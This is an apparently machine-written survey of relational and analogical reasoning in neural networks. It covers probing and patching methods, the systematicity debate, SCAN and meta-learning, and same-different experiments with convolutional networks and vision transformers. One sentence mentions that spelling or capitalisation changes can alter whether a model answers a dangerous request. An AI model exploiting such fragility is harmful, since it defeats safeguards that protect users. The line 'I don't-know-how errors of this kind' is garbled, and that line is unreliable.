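# Relational and analogical reasoning in neural networks

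## Features, relations and how to tell which a network has learned

Relational reasoning is reasoning about how things relate to one another rather than about the properties of each thing alone. Examples are seeing that two shapes match or that one number is larger than another. Analogical reasoning applies a pattern of such relations from one situation to another that involves different things, as when a teacher explains an atom by comparing it to the solar system. Psychologists have long studied both abilities in children, adults and apes. Both can also be studied in artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, which learn from large amounts of example data.

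Researchers agree that neural networks learn features of single things, but they disagree about whether networks also learn relations between things and can apply those relations to new things. Sceptics suspect that a network mostly learns surface regularities that correlate with the relation, and some argue that relational reasoning needs explicit symbols, which ordinary networks lack. Others point to models that answer relational questions well on new material, and to traces of the relations in the models' internal workings. Much of the disagreement is about what should count as evidence.

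### Features and relations

A feature here is a property of one thing taken alone, such as its colour, height or spelling. A relation holds between two or more things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) distinguishes the two by the number of places to fill. "Black" has one, "adjacent to" has two and "between" has three. Order often matters. A cat on a mat differs from a mat on a cat, although, as *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup* points out, both have the same objects and the same relation of support, with the roles swapped. Order doesn't matter for some relations, such as marriage (if Ann is married to Ben, Ben is married to Ann). For others, such as "taller than", reversing the order always makes a true statement false. If Ann is taller than Ben, Ben cannot be taller than Ann.

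"Taller than" also shows why the features of one thing are not enough to determine a relation. If Ann is 170 cm tall, she is taller than Ben when he is 165 cm but not after he grows to 175 cm, though nothing about her has changed. Their two heights together do determine who is taller, so a network could store only each person's height and still get the relation right by comparing heights when a question comes up. It could also have memorised "taller than Ben" as a fact about Ann, in which case it would answer that one question correctly without having learned the relation.

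Analogy depends on relations between relations. For example, Ann is taller than Ben, an oak is taller than a birch, and the relation in the first pair is the same as the relation in the second. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* calls a relation between objects, such as "taller than", a first-order relation, and a relation between relations, such as "the same as" here, a higher-order relation.

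Researchers who study the insides of networks use "feature" more broadly than this report does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as any geometric structure in a model's internal activity that tracks a concept and affects what the model does. A relation could be a feature under that definition, but not under the one used here.

### What happens inside a network

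A neural network processes vectors, which are lists of numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple non-linear function. Training means showing the network an example, measuring the error in its output, adjusting every weight to reduce that error slightly, and repeating this many times. The vector a network assigns to an object or a token (a word or piece of a word) is called an embedding. A representation is the pattern of numbers, at any layer, that stands for an input or part of it.

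Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector for each token, and every layer adds to it. One part of each layer processes each token's vector separately, so information can move between tokens only through the other part, which consists of attention heads.

An attention head moves information between positions by comparing them. From each token's current vector the head computes three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value, using weights that training has set. The query works like a search request and the key like a label that the request may or may not fit, while the value holds what the head will pass along. To update token $t$, the head multiplies its query $q_t$ with the key $k_{t'}$ of each token $t'$ that it can see, entry by entry, and sums the products. A high sum means a good fit. It then scales the sums by the square root of the vectors'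 length $d$ and turns them into weights that add up to one:

$$a_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Finally, the head sums the values in these proportions, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the vector of token $t$. Each score depends on two tokens at once, so a head meets at least a basic requirement for representing a relation.

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give an example of attention heads working together. A text mentions "Aunt Sally" and, some lines later, "Aunt" again. An earlier head has recorded at "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". A later head, called an induction head, matches the new "Aunt" to that record, attends to "Sally" and makes it the likely next word. This kind of copying is widely thought to be a building block of in-context learning, in which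 a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. The model has to infer from the prompt what the examples have in common.

Four levels of evidence can help show whether a network has learned a relation. The network may answer correctly, and it may also answer correctly about things absent from its training. Researchers may be able to decode the relation from the network's vectors, and altering those vectors may change its answers.

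### Right answers

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked language models questions such as whether Cristiano Ronaldo was born before Messi, a relation like "taller than" but with years in place of centimetres. They included only people whose dates the model could state correctly. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, got 75.6% of the comparisons right with the best of ten phrasings and 50.0%, which is chance level, with the worst. Qwen2.5 7B, another small model, ranged from 58.1% down to 3.8%. Guessing on yes/no questions would score about 50%, so the 3.8% probably reflects answers in the wrong format more than ignorance of dates.

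A poor score therefore does not show that the network lacks the relation. Barez and colleagues note more generally that tests of behaviour can confirm an ability but never rule one out. A good score can also mislead, because a network may use shortcuts, which are surface cues that give the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. If the taller person stands on the left in every photograph, a network can score 100% on "who is taller?" by always choosing the person on the left. Designers of visual puzzles have run into this problem in practice.

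### Right answers on things never seen in training

Testing a network on new items rules out many shortcuts, but only if the items differ from the training items in the right way. *Configural relations* reports experiments in which people and image-classifying networks learned categories such as "same" (the two shapes in the picture match) and "inside" (a red dot lies within a closed outline). The networks learned to sort the training pictures and new pictures in the same style, so they would have passed a test that stopped there. Unlike people, they did not carry the relation over to other kinds of image.

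In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) gave models that handle both images and text a test from developmental psychology. The model sees two sample images with the same made-up label, such as two rows of shapes that both run small, large, small, and must choose which of two new images the label also fits. The relational match repeats the pattern with new objects, while the object match reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern. When answering directly, GPT-5.4-mini chose the relational match in 32% of trials and GPT-5.4 in all of them. In Google's open Gemma 4 family, the rate rose from 26.3% for the smallest model to 100% for the largest. Young children favor the object match at first and shift toward the relational match with age, and the models shift in the same direction with size.

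This is good evidence, but a model could pick the "right" image without looking at the pattern of sizes and colours. All objects in a sample share one shape, as do those in the relational match, whereas the object match always mixes shapes, so noticing uniform shape would be enough. When Minegishi and colleagues added random variation to colours and sizes but left shapes alone, the rate for one small Gemma model fell from about 75% to about 50%, so that model must have been using colour or size. The rate for a larger one fell only from about 100% to about 92%, which could mean that it perceives colours and sizes more accurately or that it relies partly on shape. Success on new items cannot rule out that a model is using some other rule that agrees with the intended one on every item in the test.

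### Reading a relation off the vectors

Looking inside the network can narrow the possibilities. The most common tool is the probe, a simple model trained to predict a given property from the network's internal vectors. A linear probe predicts the property from a vector $h$ as $Wh + b$, fitting $W$ and $b$ on labelled examples without changing the network. El-Shangiti and colleagues fitted a linear model of this sort to the vectors at people's names, and it predicted birth years with an $R^2$ above 0.8, where 1 is perfect prediction. However, a birth year is a feature of one person, and finding it at each name does not show that the network compares two people's birth years.

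A probe can also mislead. Suppose a researcher feeds a network a thousand sentences of the form "X is standing next to Y", all about famous people, and trains a probe on the network's vectors to predict whether X is taller than Y. The probe is right 90% of the time. But in 90% of the sentences the taller person is a basketball player and the other is not, and the probe has only learned to detect who plays basketball. On pairs of basketball players it would do no better than chance. The network may represent a lot about each person without representing who is taller.

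*Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes how a probe that seems to find grammatical category may rely on the identity of individual words, which determines the category. Barez and colleagues describe one safeguard, which is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. Keeping the probe simple also matters, because a sufficiently complex one can find almost any structure, even in a network with random weights.

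Even if a probe correctly detects a relation in a network, the network may never use it. Information can be left over from earlier processing without any later layer using it. This is the most important limit on probing, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the method, recommends intervening on the network to find out what it uses. The review adds that probes are mainly useful to researchers who already have an idea of which property to look for.

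Representational similarity analysis needs no training of a probe. It compares how alike a network's vectors are across inputs with the pattern that a hypothesis predicts. Minegishi and colleagues took one vector per image at each layer, computed the similarity of every pair, and correlated the results with two predictions:

| Pair of images | If the model groups by relation | If the model groups by object |
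|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 and sample 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each sample and the relational match | 1 | 0 |
| Each sample and the object match | 0 | 1 |
| Relational match and object match | 0 | 0 |

In the smallest Qwen3.5 model, which answered at chance, the vectors followed the object column at every depth. In two larger models they followed the object column in the early layers and then switched to the relation column, about 45% of the way through one model and 30% through the other. The two columns correlate at −0.5, so a layer that fits one perfectly must fit the other badly. This explains some of the opposite movement in the two fits, but not the switch from object to relation.

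A similarity analysis may miss a relation that a network computes correctly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute an easy feature and a hard, highly non-linear one, both without error on new data. The easy feature accounted for over half of the variation in the network's vectors and the hard one for about 5%, so in a similarity analysis the network looks like one that learned only the easy feature. This matters for relations because some of them are non-linear. One of the paper's examples of a non-linear function is XOR, which is true exactly when two yes/no inputs differ and is therefore the simplest form of the relation "different". *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows a related problem, which is that networks that do the same job can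 produce quite different similarity patterns when the inputs have symmetries.

### Altering the vectors

As a working test, Lampinen and colleagues count internal activity as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the information from it and changing it changes behaviour in the expected way. Activation patching tests the second condition. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but replaces one vector with its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that vector carries information about the landmark and the model uses it. Researchers can repeat this for every layer or head to map where the information is.

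When a model behaves as expected on one prompt but not on an altered version, copying a vector from the first run into the second tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs the vector. The two tests can give different results. For example, if two heads do the same job, disabling either one changes little.

El-Shangiti and colleagues used a method similar to patching, but they shifted the vector at the second person's name along the direction that encoded birth year instead of copying in another vector. This changed the model's answers to "born before?" more often than a shift in a random direction did, which suggests that the model uses the stored years when it compares them. However, their measure counts any changed answer, whether or not it changed in the way the new year would require.

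Minegishi and colleagues patched single attention heads in a Gemma 4 model, with the relational match as image A in one run and image B in the other. Patching most heads made no difference. One head in a late layer strongly supported the relational match, and one in a middle layer supported the object match. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts, which here is which image is the relational match. The late head may work out the relation, or it may pass on a choice that other parts of the model already made.

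*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists further risks. A patch may change several correlated variables at once or put the network into an internal state that no real input would produce, and an explanation may cover only a narrow set of prompts. Patching only part of a vector can produce a separate illusion, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes. Networks can also compensate for damage. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components replaced about 70% of what the disabled ones had contributed.

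A network can sometimes fully compensate for losing its relational heads. When Minegishi and colleagues set the three strongest relational heads of their Gemma model to zero, its direct answers fell to chance. With those heads still at zero, the model chose the relational match every time if it reasoned step by step in words before answering.

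## The argument that relational thought needs symbols

In the 1980s many psychologists took up connectionism, the view that the mind works like a neural network. In 1988 two cognitive scientists, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that connectionism could not explain how people think about relations. They thought the mind must be a symbolic system, which works on explicit variables, roles and rules. A variable is a placeholder that any item can fill, and a role is a place in a relation, such as the lover or the loved. Their argument has four steps:

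1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. A symbolic system that can represent one of these thoughts can represent the other, because it builds both from the same parts.
3. A network of associations can represent one without the other.
4. So a network is either a wrong theory of thought, or a right one only because it implements a symbolic system, as a computer's circuits implement a program.

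### How the argument works

Fodor and Pylyshyn call the ability in the first step systematicity. They imagine someone who learns English by memorising an enormous phrase book. This person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker has such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn call a mind that does "punctate" and claim that no such minds exist. They were prepared to bet that most animals are systematic too, so that an animal able to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

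A symbolic system writes the thought that John loves the girl as $R(a,b)$, where $R$ stands for "loves", $a$ for John and $b$ for the girl. One of its rules is that $R(t,t')$ is a possible thought for any terms $t$ and $t'$. This rule yields both $R(a,b)$ and $R(b,a)$, and with $n$ terms it yields all $n^2$ combinations.

In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, a unit or group of units stands for a whole thought, and nothing in the wiring connects the unit for $R(a,b)$ to the unit for $R(b,a)$. They also considered networks with units for features such as "John as lover" and "the girl as loved". These features include the roles, but "John as lover" is no more connected to "John as loved" than to "has a handle", so a network could again have one without the other. A connectionist could include both units every time, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this explains nothing unless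 some mechanism ensures that every mind has both.

The cognitive psychologist Gary Marcus made a related argument in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), about rules rather than sentences. Suppose a network has four input units and four output units, one for each digit of a binary number, and learns to copy the input. All the training numbers are even, so the last digit is always 0. People who see 1010 → 1010 and 0100 → 0100 will usually copy 1111 as 1111, but the network tends to answer 1110. The reason is the learning rule, which changes each weight by

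$$\Delta w = \eta\,\delta\,x$$

where $x$ is the activity that arrives through the connection, $\delta$ is the error signal at the receiving unit and $\eta$ is a small step size. For the last input unit $x$ is always 0, so the weights leading out of it never change. The last output unit, meanwhile, only ever learns to stay off. What the network learns about copying the other three digits does not help, because each output unit has its own weights.

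The failure depends on how the network represents numbers. A network with a single input unit whose activity equals the number, connected with weight 1 to a single output unit, would copy any number. So Marcus's argument applies to networks that spread a variable over many units and learn about each unit separately, which was the usual design.

### Do the premises hold?

People are not fully systematic when they learn something new. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, taught 25 people a small made-up language. Some words stood for coloured circles and others were instructions. If "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant "three times", "dax fep" meant three red circles. Given 14 examples, people responded to new phrases exactly right 80.7% of the time. In about a quarter of their errors, they gave one circle per word, as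 though the instruction words were also colours. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a 2026 essay in defence of connectionism, gives a range of 70–90% for such tests and concludes that critics of networks overstate how systematic people are.

I don't-know-how errors of this kind do less damage to the first premise than they might seem to.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim is about people who have already mastered a language, and their critics have not produced an English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" but not "The girl loves John." Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, add that someone can have an ability and still make mistakes. For example, a person might stumble over a sentence about Bill after a bad experience with someone named Bill. By the same reasoning, a network's mistakes do not always show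 that it lacks an ability.

The second premise is also weaker than it looks. Someone could write the rule so that only John can fill the first place, and the system would still be symbolic but have gaps. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this and claim only that symbolic systems are systematic "by default", since a gap takes an extra rule. A network, by contrast, needs something extra to avoid gaps.

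Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that several researchers had already built networks with structured representations. One of them, Paul Smolensky, combined a vector for each role with a vector for whatever fills it, so that John can be recovered as a part of both thoughts. The third premise is therefore not true of all networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn can hardly deny this, because they agree that a network can implement a symbolic system.

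Learning would also explain why there are no punctate minds if every child hears a language in which any name can fill either role, and if learning from such a language reliably produces systematic speakers. Goodale and Mascarenhas object with an imaginary language of only four sentences, $aRa$, $aRb$, $bRa$ and $bRb$. A mind could store it as a list, but the list would not explain why every speaker has all four sentences. The way speakers learned the list might explain this, however. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) side with the symbolic camp in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. They argue that a single systematic network proves nothing against Fodor and Pylyshyn, but accept that a training method that reliably produced such networks would.

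*Systematicity redux* presents the fourth step as a dilemma, in which connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a "language of thought" and so offers no alternative to it. Fodor and Pylyshyn draw a comparison with the VAX, a computer of the time. A VAX is physically a network of switching elements, but anyone who wants to know how it reasons should study its program.

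A neural network need not implement a symbolic system; symbolic rules may only approximate what it does. If it implements one, its internal states should correspond to the symbols and its processing to the rules, and its errors should come mainly from limits such as running out of memory. If the rules are only an approximation, its errors should also depend on details the rules ignore, such as which name fills a role. The network's own workings then explain behaviour that the symbolic description cannot, and the network replaces the symbolic theory.

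### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the thought experiment into a test called SCAN. A network reads a command such as "jump twice" and must produce the actions JUMP JUMP. Thirteen words, including "left", "around", "thrice" and "after", combine to make 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and were then the standard design for language. They held back different commands for testing.

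| Commands in the test | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on it alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on it alone | 1.2% |

The networks could pass the random test after training on a small share of the commands. One trained on only 4% of them got about 93% of the rest right. But the networks failed on new commands containing "jump", although they had seen "run twice", "walk twice" and "look twice". Their success with "turn left" is not a real exception, because the turning action also occurs in other training commands, such as "walk left".

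Lake and Baroni looked at the vectors to see why. The vector for "run" was close to the one for "look", with a cosine similarity of 0.73 (1 means the same direction). The nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", with a similarity of only 0.15. Training had provided no evidence that jumping was the same sort of thing as running, so the network did not treat them alike. When Lake and Baroni added combinations with "jump" to the training, accuracy on the others rose gradually, to 38.3% with 8 examples and 88.4% with 32. A system that had the rule "$x$ twice means $x$ $x$" would not need 32 examples. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", which is the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said no mind has.

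A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), tested new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right", and confirmed the failures. Convolutional networks later did better, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) their errors were still unsystematic. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) raised the concern that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation, so even a good score might not have meant much.

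### Practice in being systematic

In their 2023 paper, Lake and Baroni used meta-learning to give a network practice at the skill it lacked. In meta-learning, a network trains on many small tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. Each of the 100,000 training tasks had its own made-up language, with four colour words and three instruction words whose meanings changed from task to task. The network, a small transformer with 1.4 million weights, read some examples and then had to interpret new instructions. Word meanings from earlier tasks did not carry over, and the network's weights stayed fixed during the test, so it had to infer each new language from the examples.

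The network got 82.4% of answers right on the test that people took, and people got 80.7% right. It also made similar errors, but this is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had included typical human errors in its training at roughly the rate people make them. A symbolic model that already had the correct grammar and the same error tendencies predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. The network's predictions were clearly better than the symbolic model's on a different task, in which people guessed the meanings of unknown words without any examples.

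On SCAN's "jump" test, the error rate was 99.27% for an ordinary transformer and 0.22% after similar meta-learning. The error rate was still 100% on SCAN's longer sequences and on new sentence structures in COGS, a test in which networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new task resembles the training tasks and fails otherwise.

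Woydt and colleagues later found that 179 of the 200 validation tasks used combinations of instruction rules that were already in the training tasks, ignoring which words and colours went with them, so the network could have been recalling these patterns. They also ran each test question ten times and got inconsistent answers, with only 41% right on the worst task. However, they seem to have used the version trained to imitate human errors, so some of the inconsistency may be by design.

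Goodale and Mascarenhas used the version of the network trained only on correct answers. They generated 100 new instructions in the language that people had learned, and tested the network on each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was perfect on 51 instructions, sometimes wrong on 24 and always wrong on 25. On one instruction, its accuracy depended on which colour it had to generalise to, from 16% for yellow to 62% for green. No rule mentions yellow, so an implementation of the rules should not make errors of this kind.

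Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the rule "three times" to "$n$ times". The network had trained on rules that produced two to eight circles, and it could learn from examples to repeat something two to eight times, though less accurately as the number rose. It could not learn to repeat something nine times, or once. Repeating something once is copying it, so that failure is close to Marcus's example. When they trained a new network without rules of length four, it could not reliably learn "four times" either, although four is in the middle of the range. They expect people would have no trouble with this, but did not test any.

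These results are strong evidence against the claim that the 2023 network met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but much weaker evidence for Goodale and Mascarenhas's wider conclusion that current networks without built-in symbolic structure do not behave systematically. Neither group tested a large language model. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite only one result for such a model, a 2023 score of 58% by GPT-4 on Lake and Baroni's task.

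### Symbols as a description of the problem

Lake has since moved further from the symbolic side. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue that networks now show the abilities that people used to cite as evidence for symbols in the mind. Networks can combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, language models can write a proof that there are infinitely many primes as a Shakespearean poem, and image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. Networks can also produce new structures. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure absent from its training data. After suitable training, networks can also learn rules from a few examples.

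Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that some of this evidence is anecdotal, and they list several gaps between models and people. Changes in capitalisation or spelling can alter whether a model answers a dangerous request. Image generators sometimes give a property to the wrong object. Language models learn from trillions of words, while a child needs perhaps 10 to 100 million. But people are not perfectly systematic either. For example, both people and language models are more likely to judge an argument valid if its conclusion is believable.

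Griffiths and colleagues argue that an explanation of what a neural network does still has to mention symbols. They use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the way it solves it. Aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, and feathers and muscles explain how they do it. On this view, logic and grammar are like aerodynamics because they describe the problems that minds and networks face, while something more like a neural network solves them. The networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, which are symbolic systems, and this training seems critical to their abilities.

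If a neural network and a symbolic system can both perform a task, people's ability to perform it does not show whether people resemble the network or the symbolic system. This part of the argument seems right to me.

Griffiths and colleagues leave open the possibility that the networks have come to implement symbolic systems during training. They cite attention heads in language models that behave somewhat like symbol processors and call for research on when one system counts as implementing another.

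Defenders of symbols have a good reply, which Goodale and Mascarenhas make against the 2023 network. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why there are no minds that can think $aRb$ but not $bRa$. Showing that a network can behave systematically, which they never denied, does not answer that question. Griffiths and colleagues' account strengthens the reply. If networks become systematic only by learning from symbolic systems, then the systematicity was already in the data because people put it there, and we still need to explain how people came to have it.

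The connectionist answer in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* is that people are good at finding patterns and poor at logic, so they invented symbols as external tools. With practice they learn to imitate these tools in their heads, but never perfectly, which is why even professional mathematicians publish flawed proofs. The essay's main evidence about machines comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system that searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check, reached silver-medal level after people translated the problems for it. A year later a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold. General-purpose language models have since found a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture, a problem open for almost 90 years.

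These results show that a system can do advanced mathematics without being restricted to formal reasoning steps. They are weaker evidence about whether the network has developed its own variables and roles. Mathematicians' mistakes don't show whether people use variables and roles either, since a symbolic system with too little memory would also make mistakes. It would help to know whether people's mistakes depend on the content of a problem when its logical form stays the same, as the network's did with yellow.

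## Same and different: the simplest relation

Sameness is the simplest relation on which to test the argument about symbols. A symbolic system can write it as $x = x$, a rule that holds whatever the variable stands for. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018) mentions an experiment in which newborn ducklings learned the concept from a single example. But networks that could sort photographs into a thousand categories had trouble with it for years.

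### Why sameness is not a feature

A network can recognise a dog by adding up evidence such as floppy ears and a long snout. It can't recognise sameness this way, because a blue triangle on the left of a picture doesn't count for or against "same" until it is compared with what is on the right. In Quanta Magazine (2021), Matthew Ricci called sameness the simplest question about an image that has "nothing to do with its features".

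A short proof makes this precise. Take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and a unit that answers "same" when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$ and "different" otherwise. To be right about all four pairs, it needs

$$
\begin{aligned}
(0,0)\text{ same:}\quad & b > 0 \\
(1,1)\text{ same:}\quad & w_1 + w_2 + b > 0 \\
(1,0)\text{ different:}\quad & w_1 + b \le 0 \\
(0,1)\text{ different:}\quad & w_2 + b \le 0
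\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two "same" lines gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. Adding the two "different" lines gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$. These cannot both be true, so no choice of weights works. If the unit instead outputs "different" above the threshold, the inequalities reverse and lead to the same contradiction.

One more layer solves the problem. Let $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Their sum is $|x_1 - x_2|$, which is zero exactly when the inputs match, for any two numbers. Networks with several layers can therefore compute sameness, but in a picture each object covers many pixels and can be anywhere, so it is much less obvious that training will produce a comparison that works for all objects in all places.

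### Convolutional networks

Most of the early tests used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and combine what the filters detect over many layers. In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine such networks on the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 yes/no problems about simple closed curves, with a million training images per problem. Some problems ask whether shapes are the same, and others ask about position, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. The networks did worse on the same-different problems than on the spatial ones, and barely beat chance on two same-different problems. One of the two asks whether one shape is the mirror image of the other. People learned it from about six examples on average, according to Ricci and colleagues.

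The 23 problems use different kinds of picture, so the pictures could have caused the difference. Kim and colleagues made a test that used the same images for a same-different question and a spatial one. Each image had two small square patterns of random pixels on a blank background. They trained one group of networks to detect whether the patterns were identical, and another to detect whether they lay side by side or one above the other. The networks always learned the spatial question almost immediately. On the same-different question, more than half of the training runs never got above chance once the image was larger than 60 by 60 pixels, even with 20 million training images.

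Enlarging the patterns, by contrast, did no harm. A 3-by-3 pattern of two-valued pixels has 512 possible versions and a 7-by-7 pattern more than 500 trillion, so the networks cannot have been memorising patterns. Kim and colleagues suggest that they learned "subtraction templates", filters whose positive and negative regions cancel out when identical patterns fall on them. Each template computes the $x_1 - x_2$ of the solution above, but for only one relative position of the two patterns. By my count, 4-by-4 patterns have about 6,300 relative positions in a 60-pixel image and about 62,000 in a 180-pixel image. The explanation fits the learning curves well, but Kim and colleagues inferred it from those curves and did not find the templates inside the networks.

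When Kim and colleagues separated the two patterns in advance and gave each to its own copy of the network, the task became easy. They concluded that the original network lacked a way to pick out individual objects, which brains may do through attention and other feedback.

Their networks had at most six convolutional layers in the first experiment. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke and colleagues, 2021) used ResNet-50, which has 50 layers and no feedback connections, and it learned the same-different problems. In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* (2022), Puebla and Bowers objected that the test images came from the same generator as the training images. They trained similar networks on the original curves and tested them on nine new sets of shapes. They scored each network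 by the probability that it rates a random "same" picture as more likely to be "same" than a random "different" picture, so 0.5 is chance.

ResNet-50 scored above 0.9 on new pictures in the original style and above 0.8 on the three sets that looked most like that style. On four other sets it scored 0.7 or less. One of these used polygons filled in with black and another used polygons drawn in a random colour, though neither change affects whether two shapes match.

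Puebla and Bowers then trained networks on all ten sets at once and tested them on four new ones. This time the networks also learned to say whether the lower shape was to the left or right of the upper one, and they did this almost perfectly on the new sets, so they could process the new pictures. But they were still poor at same-different on three of the four, including one that was a copy of a training set with a single horizontal line added to each shape. Most of the errors were "same" answers to shapes that differed.

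They concluded that current convolutional networks cannot learn same-different relations and that a solution may need some kind of symbolic machinery. Their tests show that their networks had not learned a general relation, as *Configural relations* had also found, but are much weaker evidence about what other training could achieve. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that convolutional networks can learn the relation through meta-learning, the kind of practice on many small tasks that Lake and Baroni used with made-up languages.

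### Pretrained vision transformers

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) changed both the network's architecture and its pretraining. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them as tokens, so its attention heads can compare any two patches from the first layer on, while a convolutional network can compare distant parts of an image only in its deeper layers. The most successful model was a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, a method in which a network learns to match 400 million images with their captions. Tartaglini and colleagues then trained it on 6,400 same-different pictures of one type and tested it on new objects of all four types. The table gives the median percentage of correct answers over five training runs.

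| Trained on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The model trained on squiggles generalised the relation to every other type, while the one trained on photographs was at chance on squiggles. Squiggles differ only in shape, whereas two photographed objects usually differ in colour and texture too, so a network that learns from photographs can do well without comparing shapes. Tartaglini and colleagues checked this with pairs that had the same colour and texture but different shapes. After training on coloured shapes, the model classified 89% of these pairs as "same". After training on the same shapes in plain grey, it classified only 2% as "same". I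 would not count the 89% as a plain failure to learn sameness, because different objects in the coloured training pictures always differed in colour, texture and shape, so the model never saw a pair that was different in shape alone.

The hardest test used realistic pictures of three-dimensional objects on a table, turned to random angles so that two copies of an object never matched pixel for pixel. CLIP-trained vision transformers got 80–90% right without any training on such pictures, and no other combination of network and pretraining did so consistently. The result is a little fragile, since one of the five runs on squiggles transferred much worse than the others. Most of the "different" pairs in these tests were unrelated objects, so the tests don't show how well the model would do on Puebla and Bowers's near misses, such as two arrows that differ only in which way the heads point.

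### Perceiving objects, then comparing them

High scores on new pictures do not show how the network reaches its answers. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) looked inside a CLIP-trained vision transformer that judged whether two objects matched in both colour and shape. They measured how much information each attention head moved into an object's patches from outside the object. In the early layers, most heads moved information within one object. About halfway through the network, heads began to move information from one object to the other. Lepori and colleagues call these the perceptual and relational stages.

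In the perceptual stage, the network stored colour and shape in separate parts of its vectors. Lepori and colleagues gave it a picture of two objects that differed only in colour, and replaced the colour part of one object's vectors with the colour part from another picture. This changed the network's output to "same". The swap worked only in the early layers, before the network compared the objects.

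They also tested how general the comparison was by giving both objects invented colour or shape vectors that matched no object in the data. If the network can compare any vectors it is given, it should output "same" for two identical invented vectors and "different" for two different ones. This worked well when the invented vectors were sums of familiar ones, less well when they were blends, and not at all when they were random numbers. The network had therefore learned something more general than a list of known objects, but less general than $x = x$, which would hold for the random vectors too.

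A vision transformer that Lepori and colleagues trained from scratch did not develop the two stages, and it got only 76.5% of new pictures right. When they trained another with an extra objective that rewarded it for keeping colour and shape apart, accuracy rose to 94.6%. An extra objective that pushed its attention heads into the two stages worked nearly as well, at 93.9%. These improvements are good evidence that the stages help.

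### Sameness between relations

Lepori and colleagues also used a harder task, relational match-to-sample. Each picture has four objects in two pairs, and the answer is "same" if both pairs match or if neither does. For example, the answer is "same" for a pair of red circles and a pair of green squares, and also for a circle beside a star and a triangle beside a cross. The network has to judge each pair and then compare the judgements, so the task is about a relation between relations.

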